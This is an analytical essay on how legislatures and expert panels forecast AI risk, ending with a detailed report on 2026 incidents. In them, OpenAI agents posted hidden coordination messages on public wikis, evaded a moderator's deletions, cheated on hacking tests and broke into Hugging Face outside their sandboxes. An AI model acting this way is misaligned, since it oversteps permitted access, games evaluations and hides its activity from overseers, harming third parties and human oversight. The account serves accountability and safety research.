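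Chinese officials may also have known. He Jiankui mentioned in messages discussing the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

### Publication, funding or registration

Reviewers who check research at publication can see actual results, as the NSABB did, but the check does little to prevent dangerous work. Nature received He Jiankui's paper about a week before the news broke and was at first willing to send it to reviewers. Nobody there could have stopped the births, and the journal's confidentiality rules discouraged its editors from raising an alarm. JAMA later had 11 experts review the paper, including George Church of Harvard, who said JAMA had rejected it. A scientist can also avoid this check by never seeking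 publication.

Review at the funding stage can stop an experiment before it begins, but only if the researcher needs the reviewer's money. Such review would probably have worked for the ferret studies, which the NIH supported. It is unclear who paid for the gene-editing experiment. He Jiankui said he used his savings and university start-up funds, and an official inquiry in Guangdong province concluded that he had raised the money himself. But The Scientist's *CRISPR Babies Trial May Have Been Government Funded* reports that STAT found earlier documents in which he claimed government support. If the government did pay, its review failed to stop him, and otherwise no funder had a reason to review the experiment.

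Compulsory registration before work starts can require disclosure from everyone, however they are funded. If He Jiankui had been required to post his plan when he sought ethics approval in March 2017, it would have been public 13 months before he reported the pregnancy. The entry would have described transferring edited embryos into women, which was alarming even without results. A reporter, or a parliamentary researcher with no scientific training, could have found it by searching for "embryo" and "gene editing". The proposed US federal register of frontier developers would apply a related idea to AI.

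Someone prepared to forge an ethics approval is unlikely to register honestly. He Jiankui avoided regulators throughout, and registered only when a journal's rule gave him a reason to do so. This suggests making timely registration a condition of the recognition scientists want and the customers and licences companies need. In 2019 an expert panel proposed that the World Health Organization create an international registry of gene-editing experiments, and that journals refuse papers from projects that were not on it. The rule would have to require registration before the first patient joins. Nature's rule allowed He Jiankui to register after the twins were born, so the entry helped a reporter but came too late to protect them.

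For experiments like the ferret studies, a fully public registry could also give others dangerous ideas. The public entry could list only the laboratory, the pathogen, the funder and the general purpose, while a review body keeps the protocol confidential. Even those entries would have been enough for a congressional committee in 2011 to learn that two laboratories were trying to make bird flu spread between mammals, while there was still time to ask whether they should.

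## What parliaments and expert panels said about AI, 2017–2026

AI researchers published most of their important results until the early 2020s. The parliaments and expert panels that studied AI therefore had less to uncover than outsiders did when He Jiankui hid his trial or the US Army hid the purpose of the Hanford plant. These bodies had to read the published work, question the right people and judge where the technology was going. Enough time has passed to check much of what they said.

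### France and Britain before ChatGPT

In March 2017 the French Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment, a joint body of deputies and senators, unanimously adopted *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, a report meant to calm the debate about AI. Its rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, traced public anxiety to an open letter that 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed in January 2015. They thought the letter had no scientific basis. They accepted that superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, might be a real threat in the long run, but called its arrival in the short or medium term "just a fantasy".

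They were unfair to the letter, which came with a research agenda by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues that drew on a large technical literature. Their forecast cannot be tested because they did not define the medium term in years. They correctly predicted that private companies from America and potentially China would dominate the field. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones.

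A year later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar view in *AI in the UK* (2018), after a much larger inquiry. It received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network. One witness was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence. The committee concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It also wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Its source for this was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science.

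The committee doubted that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would keep producing advances. Witnesses told it that such systems needed too much data and could seldom apply what they learned in one task to another. It also cited a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique, that the deep learning revolution might be nearing its end. It concluded that enthusiasm for deep learning risked distracting from work that could produce the next big advances.

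This was a sensible hedge as funding advice, since researchers had wrongly written off neural networks before, but it failed as a forecast. In June 2017, the month the Lords appointed the committee, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That December, as the hearings ended, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that a network's errors fall predictably as its training data grows. Eight weeks after the committee reported, OpenAI released the first GPT model. It had learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and then, with a little extra training, beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tests. Witnesses had called this kind of transfer between tasks very difficult.

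The committee did better on misuse. Its report opened with an imagined day on which a faked video shows a member of Parliament attacking her party leader, and a fraudster's email copies the style of the reader's partner. Both kinds of deception became common within a few years. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a British think tank's response published the next day, criticised the Lords for setting superintelligent machines aside, but little public evidence supported that objection at the time.

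### Reports written after ChatGPT

The German Bundestag's research committee commissioned a study of language models on 10 February 2023, 72 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, had two months to write it. Technology assessors had been watching this research for some time, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. The resulting study, *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing* (Albrecht, 2023), described a chatbot that could write essays and computer programs on demand. It came out on 21 April and served as the basis for a committee hearing five days later, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023).

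Parliament's study took far less time than the 18 months or more that the US Office of Technology Assessment needed. But OpenAI had published its paper on GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in May 2020. In one of the paper's experiments, people trying to tell the model's short news articles from human ones were right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Parliament ordered its study almost three years later, when millions of people were already using ChatGPT.

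The French office, OPECST, was slower still. It called for "continuous monitoring" of AI in 2017 but did not produce another general report on the subject until late 2024. OPECST presented the new report as an extension of its 2017 work. The rapporteurs, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, compared France's AI strategy with almost 20 others and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the summit Paris was to host in February 2025. In a foresight note for Austria's parliament, the Academy of Sciences described the hostile machines of popular fantasy as still far off (ÖAW, 2023). It gave no date, and the judgement remained in a November 2024 update.

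In the United States, four senators led by Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums in late 2023 with more than 150 experts, including the heads of most leading AI companies. In May 2024 they published a roadmap for AI policy that supported spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. They asked congressional committees to define AGI and assess how likely it was, but did not offer an estimate of their own.

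Britain's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was similarly cautious about AI's future in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). According to its press notice, carried in Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee endorsed leaving regulation to existing sector regulators. Its most useful warning was that the new AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name the companies responsible. Ministers have since refused to say which models the institute has tested.

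### The Lords report on language models, February 2024

The most specific forecasts came from a second House of Lords inquiry, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), in which the Communications and Digital Committee examined how the technology would develop over three years. The committee heard 41 witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence and appointed Wooldridge, whose evidence the 2018 committee had relied on, as its specialist adviser.

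Seven of the 41 witnesses, or 17 per cent, worked for companies that built such models: Stability AI, IBM, Cohere, Microsoft, Meta, Aleph Alpha and Google DeepMind. Including Hugging Face and Mozilla.ai, which promote openly available models, raises the share to 22 per cent. Nine witnesses came from government and regulators. The committee named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as makers of the most advanced closed models, but only Google DeepMind testified in person. OpenAI sent written evidence, and Anthropic is not in the list of witnesses. Three of the seven developer witnesses were policy or privacy staff, who were unlikely to be the people who knew most about what their companies' unreleased models could do.

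Developers had more influence on the findings about extreme risk than these shares suggest. The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and damage in the tens of billions of pounds, and judged that one was not likely within three years. It said most of its evidence supported this, citing one hearing and five written submissions, three of them from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The section on existential risk, meaning a threat to human life worldwide, names four sources. Two of them worked for companies that sold AI models, Cohere and Microsoft, and both were reassuring. One source for the complaint that such fears were a distraction was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

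The witnesses may still have been right, and the committee also worried about the opposite bias, in which large companies exaggerate distant dangers to win rules that keep out competitors. Russell, the most alarmed of the witnesses, said language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. In its summary, it called wider concern about these risks "exaggerated", which was a stronger claim than Russell's uncertainty supported.

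Several of its forecasts have held up well:

- No catastrophe on the scale it defined had occurred by December 2026, two months before the three years run out.
- Openly available models multiplied and improved without overtaking the best closed ones.
- It expected AI to help build AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up part of the training of the models it was itself based on.
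- It was right that images of child abuse would be an early harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, against two in the same months of 2024.

The committee's worries about elections look excessive so far. It asked for a focus on disinformation before the next general election, and described a long dispute over the result as a reasonable worst case. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral AI-made fakes during the campaign for Britain's July 2024 election, and no sign that they had changed the outcome.

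The committee expected language models to help criminals carry out familiar kinds of hacking more cheaply, with damage well short of a catastrophe. It cited a government assessment that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025, which proved narrowly correct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The committee had also described agents that might one day break into computers semi-autonomously. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, whose head of policy had testified to the committee, and members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about it.

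The committee's most valuable finding was that there were no agreed warning indicators for an AI catastrophe, as there are for a pandemic. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed this. The committee called it an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish such indicators as an immediate priority. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, saying that relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve".

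Two developers had already published something close to warning indicators. In September 2023 Anthropic set out safety levels that required stricter protections once a model made catastrophic misuse substantially easier or showed early signs of acting autonomously. In December OpenAI published a framework that scored its models from "low" to "critical" on hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The committee's discussion of warning indicators mentions neither document. The companies had written these documents to judge themselves, so using them would not have removed the blind spot, but the committee could have used them to ask each company how close its latest model was to the next threshold. In May 2025, less than sixteen months after the committee reported, Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological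 weapons.

The committee also missed a large survey. Citing a government paper, it told readers that some surveys gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. In early January 2024, while the committee was finishing its report, the research group AI Impacts published the answers of 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. They gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, eight years earlier, under a demanding definition in which unaided machines outperform people at every task.

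### Panels of scientists

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments set up the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It brings together about 100 experts, and some 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. Its writers review published research and, like the parliamentary committees, run no tests of their own, but they understand the research much better than a typical committee does.

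The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. It noted that experts thought AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, an honest summary that no outcome could contradict. The text was finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did much better on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note on its significance before publication. The panel has since issued shorter updates between its annual reports because the field moves too fast for a yearly one.

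The second report, in February 2026, was more concrete. It warned that models increasingly behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested, and exploited loopholes in the tests, so developers might release a dangerous capability without noticing it. The July incident at Hugging Face, which began inside a test, showed how an evaluation itself could go wrong.

The UN General Assembly established its own panel in August 2025, and the panel's 40 members began three-year terms in February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre. They published a preliminary report less than five months later. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations (2026)). The panel also warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may get clear evidence only when action can no longer help (beSpacific's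 *UN*, a repost of the announcement). This is the Collingridge dilemma again. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that governments could "no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). They could reply that the panel had not told them which safeguard would fail, or when. The first full report is due in 2027.

In July 2026 the Commons science committee published a report titled "Science diplomacy: Sovereignty, strategy, and the global race" (UK Parliament, *Select Committee Statement*, 2026). The committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to*, 2026). The MPs wanted a single plan for reducing this dependence (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026). They were right,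 but US export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June.

The MPs had specialist help. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that she is a chartered engineer with more than 20 years in industry (Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*). Oxford researchers briefed parliamentarians the day before publication. They estimated that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent.

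### How the statements fared

In the table, "borne out" means that events have so far matched the statement, and "overtaken" means that events soon contradicted it. "Too vague to test" means that the statement lacked a date or a measure. "Silent" means that the body took up the subject without saying what to expect, or took it up only after the event.

| Date | Body | Statement | What followed | Verdict |
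|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | French office (de Ganay and Gillot) | American and potentially Chinese companies lead AI research | They still do | Borne out |
| March 2017 | French office (de Ganay and Gillot) | Superintelligence in the short or medium term is a fantasy | None so far, but "medium term" has no date | Too vague to test |
| April 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | "Little to no progress" towards general AI | Within five years one model could write, translate and program | Overtaken |
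| April 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Deep learning may distract from the next big advances | Deep learning produced them | Overtaken |
| April 2023 | German office (Albrecht) | Study of language models | Ordered 72 days after ChatGPT's release | Silent |
| May 2023 | ÖAW | Hostile machines are still far off | No date given | Too vague to test |
| February 2024 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Catastrophe not likely within three years | None by December 2026 | Borne out so far |
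| February 2024 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Open models will spread but not overtake the best closed ones | Both happened as described | Borne out so far |
| May 2024 | US Senate working group | Committees should work out how likely AGI is | No estimate of its own | Silent |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Progress may be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Any outcome fits | Too vague to test |
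| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Tests may miss dangerous capabilities | OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July | Borne out |
| July 2026 | UN panel (United Nations) | Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | No measure of pace given | Too vague to test |
| July 2026 | Commons science committee | Britain cannot count on allies for access | Already happened in June | Borne out, after the event |

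Later events bore out five of the thirteen statements and overtook two. Four were too vague to judge, and two did not address the developments in question. These numbers are not a success rate, because other readers might choose different sentences from the same reports. The most common problem in this selection was vagueness. Only the 2024 Lords committee attached dates to its forecasts, which are among the easiest to check.

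### How expert forecasters did

Specialists also underestimated some AI progress, so a lack of expertise may not explain parliaments' errors. AI Impacts ran its first big survey in 2016, a year before the French report, and 352 researchers answered. Together, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, and a 10 per cent chance by 2025. The typical researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, but ChatGPT did so in 2022.

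Professional forecasters also underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. At the time, the best models scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022.

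In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI system achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

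Expertise therefore helped, but a lack of it does not fully explain the parliaments' errors. Specialists also underestimated the speed of progress, and the 2018 committee's expert witnesses had made most of its errors before it did. Specialists sometimes overestimate progress too. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them in large numbers.

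The parliaments lost some information when they passed on expert opinion. Researchers in 2016 thought that general AI was probably decades away, but they also gave it a one in ten chance within nine years, and the typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5 per cent. De Ganay and Gillot reported the first of these estimates as if it were the whole view. A 10 per cent chance is too small to plan a budget around, but it is large enough to justify asking what would show that general AI was arriving that early. A parliament can do this without technical staff by asking each expert for a probability and a date, and publishing the spread of answers.

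Committees also hear many of the same people. Wooldridge's evidence supported the 2018 finding on general AI, and he advised the 2024 inquiry. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Wendy Hall of Southampton testified to that inquiry, and in April 2026 they opened the hearings for the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). All three are well qualified, and Britain has few people of their standing, but a committee that relies on a small group is likely to share its blind spots. Committees could also consult the surveys, which reach thousands of researchers and are free to read.

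### Whether these bodies should predict at all

Defenders of parliamentary reports can object that forecast accuracy is the wrong test, because committees and assessment offices exist to advise on policy, and good advice should work in many possible futures. Baroness Stowell, the chair of the Lords committee, opened the 2023 inquiry by saying that her colleagues wanted to look at "the here and now" rather than necessarily at the future, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Much of the advice has aged better than the forecasts. In 2018 the Lords called for a global summit on AI, and Britain held one five years later. The French office's proposals for teaching AI in schools did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive.

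The objection holds for advice of that kind but not for advice on priorities, which always depends on a forecast. The 2024 committee told the government that its strategy had "skewed too far towards a narrow view of AI safety" and should turn towards opportunity. That was sensible only if the committee was right that extreme risks were remote. Stowell made the link herself when she warned against missing out because of "far-off and improbable risks", in a remark quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. Her committee had also promised a three-year outlook, and its call for evidence asked how to improve confidence in such forecasts.

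Some of these bodies also accepted a duty to warn. Congress told the Office of Technology Assessment to provide early indications of harm, and the French office said in 2017 that risks "can and must be anticipated". A body with that duty must say what evidence would change its mind and then look for it, but it doesn't have to guess the year AGI will arrive. The 2024 Lords committee came closest to doing this when it asked for warning indicators and compulsory tests.

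The government did not adopt compulsory tests in response. In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick was still asking ministers about their promise to consult and legislate on superintelligence. She told the House of Lords that experts had warned superintelligence could lead to human extinction (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In 2018 a committee of the same House had set the subject aside to focus on more mundane risks.

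## OpenAI's agents and when lawmakers learned of them, 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing acted outside their test environments. Some posted thousands of messages on public websites, and others broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The US Congress learned of both episodes that summer from public announcements. By then, some OpenAI staff had very probably seen signs of each.

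### Messages on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that, like Wikipedia, lets visitors edit its pages. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The technology site tbreak reports that agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May.

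The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, after noticing that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began to make backup copies. The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

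The moderator's mistake is understandable, because a sudden flood of links on a neglected wiki is usually spam. Nobody else looked until the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Then four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, searched the open web for traces of other agents. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Byrd is a former quantitative trader. They used the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of site to check, and found DseWiki in late August. They published their report on 4 September, and Reuters, which had seen it in advance, ran the story the same day (Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

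The detection delay was therefore 103 days, from the first successful post on 24 May to 4 September. Someone noticed the posts after nine days, but nobody published a correct interpretation of them for another 94. (Willison describes the edits of 11 May as test posts that did appear on a wiki page. If he is right, the delay was 116 days.) The researchers had no special access, so a parliamentary library could have made the same search in June, but nobody had much reason to search before 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it suspected an AI agent of breaking in. A vigilant body might have avoided most of the 50-day delay after that.

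Published counts of the posts differ mainly because they cover different sites. The researchers found roughly 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports both figures, along with Reuters's count of more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. Reuters's figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with 17,000, and it may come from an earlier count. A letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) gives a looser figure of nearly 20,000 posts on the German site.

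### What tied the posts to OpenAI

The accounts used more than 3,700 names, about half of which suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence, since anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The messages dealt with timed research tasks of the kind that AI companies set when they train and test models, which suggested that an AI developer was responsible but not which one.

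The best clue was in the wiki's public server logs. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco appeared for the first time, browsing the site as a person would, and the mass editing stopped the next day. A prankster could have invented the account names but could not easily have browsed from inside OpenAI's network. Whoever stopped the agents probably controlled them. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had found the activity and shut it down. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

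That established who had run the agents but not when the company knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson called the claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation false. Willison noted that this denial was narrow. The company did not say in its statement what it had known or when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

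The server logs and the Reuters account may both be accurate. A few researchers could have stopped a training run in June without telling executives, who then heard about it in August. If the 21 June visits mean what they seem to, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki 75 days before the public did and a month before the company's first statement about Hugging Face.

OpenAI also disputed how serious the episode was. It rejected the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki itself amounted to attempted hacking. The label matters because companies have well-established routines for reporting a hack and almost none for reporting strange behaviour by a model.

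Volunteers soon found more sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Nightingale group had identified at least 12 more by 9 September. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that an online group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. These finds are much weaker evidence than DseWiki because most consist of a handful of posts, much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not been able to trace most of the sites to any company. They can read what the agents wrote but cannot see who was running them, which DseWiki's server logs had shown.

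### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the other episode itself. On 16 July it announced that an outside party had entered its production systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Its investigators connected that activity with the break-in on 20 July, and the next day OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible. These dates come from OpenAI's fullest account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. They support a complaint by 15 state attorneys general (2026) that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after the victim had reported the intrusion.

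For the public, the detection delay was only five days, from 16 to 21 July, but inside OpenAI it was much longer. The company acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity disabled an internal service. Its security staff fixed the faults they found and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the agents' messages or what they meant. By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

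Outsiders had almost nothing to find before Hugging Face's notice, so better searching would not have helped. A duty to report the late-May sighting could have given a regulator about seven weeks' warning. But the staff who saw it would have had to recognise it as worth reporting, and according to OpenAI, nobody yet understood its wider significance.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for what happened. The agents were trying to cheat on a set of hacking tests, some of which may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up. The company had also run the tests without the safeguards it puts around the products it sells. It said its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face if the system had been switched on.

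The company took a number of steps in response:

- It locked away the internal model that was mainly responsible.
- It paused part of its training of new models and kept its largest planned training run on hold.
- It began to isolate its tests more strictly and to restrict their internet access.
- It required monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.
- It told staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

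OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when employees must raise a concern and who can stop a run. These measures are sensible, but they mostly concern what OpenAI's employees do and tell one another. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world and said it would keep sharing what it learned, but it did not commit to reporting future incidents to any government. It promised a framework for such reports only ten days later, after the wiki story had broken.

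### Six days inside OpenAI

On 26 August two outside groups published their own report on the break-in. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to the report's opening, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI twice let them come back for more data.

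OpenAI gave the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' unedited reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The investigators took no payment. According to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement restricted them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the company's own network, or whether its internal investigation was sound. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

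According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the data nominally covered 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all of it came from 7 to 13 July, the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident. This explains why some critics wrote of a single week and others of more than two.

Even with these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, concluded that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

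Many people thought the terms of the investigation were too restrictive. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators asked why the investigators had only six days and could not look at the agents' earlier activity. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to a plane-crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access and must weigh how hard to push. The investigators had so little time that they relied on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and said they could not rule out errors in this analysis.

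Greenblatt nevertheless thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. He has a point, because no American law required the company to give outsiders access, and the three investigators read transcripts that OpenAI would not give to members of Congress. The investigators also disclosed everything they had not been allowed to study.

Longer access on the same terms would not have led the investigators to the wiki, because their agreement excluded the agents' earlier activity in training, and the wiki posts of May and June were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Nine days after the investigators published, four people working from public websites revealed the posts.

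On 28 July, METR described what a thorough outside investigation of this kind should cover and what access it might need. OpenAI later allowed more access. In work published on 22 October, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. That work tested OpenAI's new defences but did not investigate what its agents had done in the spring.

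### What Congress asked and what OpenAI answered

Members of Congress reacted quickly once an episode was public. The table sets the dates side by side.

| What happened | Public wikis | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first got outside their limits | 24 May | 26 May |
| OpenAI staff saw signs | Probably by 21 June | Late May |
| Outsiders saw signs | 2 June | By 16 July |
| The public learned that OpenAI was responsible | 4 September | 21 July |
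| Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about it | 9 September | 31 July |

In a letter dated 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, and they announced the request on 3 August (MLex, *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident*, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

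Ten days later Casar sent a much more detailed letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), which Pat Ryan of New York and 27 other House Democrats also signed. They asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They already knew that the Hugging Face incident was not the only one. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute had revealed two unauthorised actions by OpenAI agents during its own tests, and a contractor that tests models for OpenAI had reported another incident.

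Four of the questions asked about other incidents, and their wording matters, because it decides whether OpenAI was asked about the wiki:

- Question 4 asked how often the models had reached the open internet without authorisation. The wiki agents had permission to read websites, though not to write on them, so OpenAI could reasonably have left them out.
- Question 13 asked how many times in the past year an agent had acted "outside its authorized boundary", in training, testing or everyday use, and how many of these events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, an affected party or the public.
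- Question 17 asked about "a few accounts" on other services that OpenAI had mentioned in a July update.
- Question 18 asked about other incidents affecting companies "in similar ways", such as breaking into their systems. A volunteer-run wiki is not obviously a company. But the question went on to ask whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action by the models.

Question 13 closely fits the wiki episode, in which agents with read-only permission wrote thousands of times. If the people drafting OpenAI's answer knew of the episode, they would have had to count it for the answer to be complete.

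OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company told Casar and his colleague Doris Matsui that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures, but it did not provide the logs. It otherwise referred them largely to material that was already public, including its blog post, a 6 August conference talk and the METR and Redwood report.

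Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" on 2 September and listed the questions that OpenAI had left open. He wrote that a footnote on unauthorised internet access acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. OpenAI had also not said how many times its agents had gone beyond their limits in the past year, or whether it had found every unauthorised action. He gave the company until 15 September to answer.

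The footnote is the closest OpenAI came to telling Congress about the wiki. Its dates match the wiki activity, but they also match the agents' earlier behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems, which the company had described in its August talk. The passage Casar quotes does not mention a website, so no reader could have worked out from it that agents had filled a public wiki with messages, and Casar evidently did not. When the story broke two days later, Ryan complained that he and Casar had asked about similar cases and OpenAI had refused to answer.

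OpenAI can say in its defence that it did not deny anything. Its account of 26 August described, in general terms, rare cases in which agents in training had left notes for one another in outside systems, but it named no sites and gave no numbers. On the evidence available, OpenAI withheld the information without giving Congress a false answer.

It was free to do this because a letter from members of Congress has no legal force. The signatories belonged to the minority party in the House, and only a committee or the House itself can issue a subpoena. On the same day, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, in a letter also published by Rep. Casar's office (2026). Ryan later promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in the November elections, but these could not start before January 2027.

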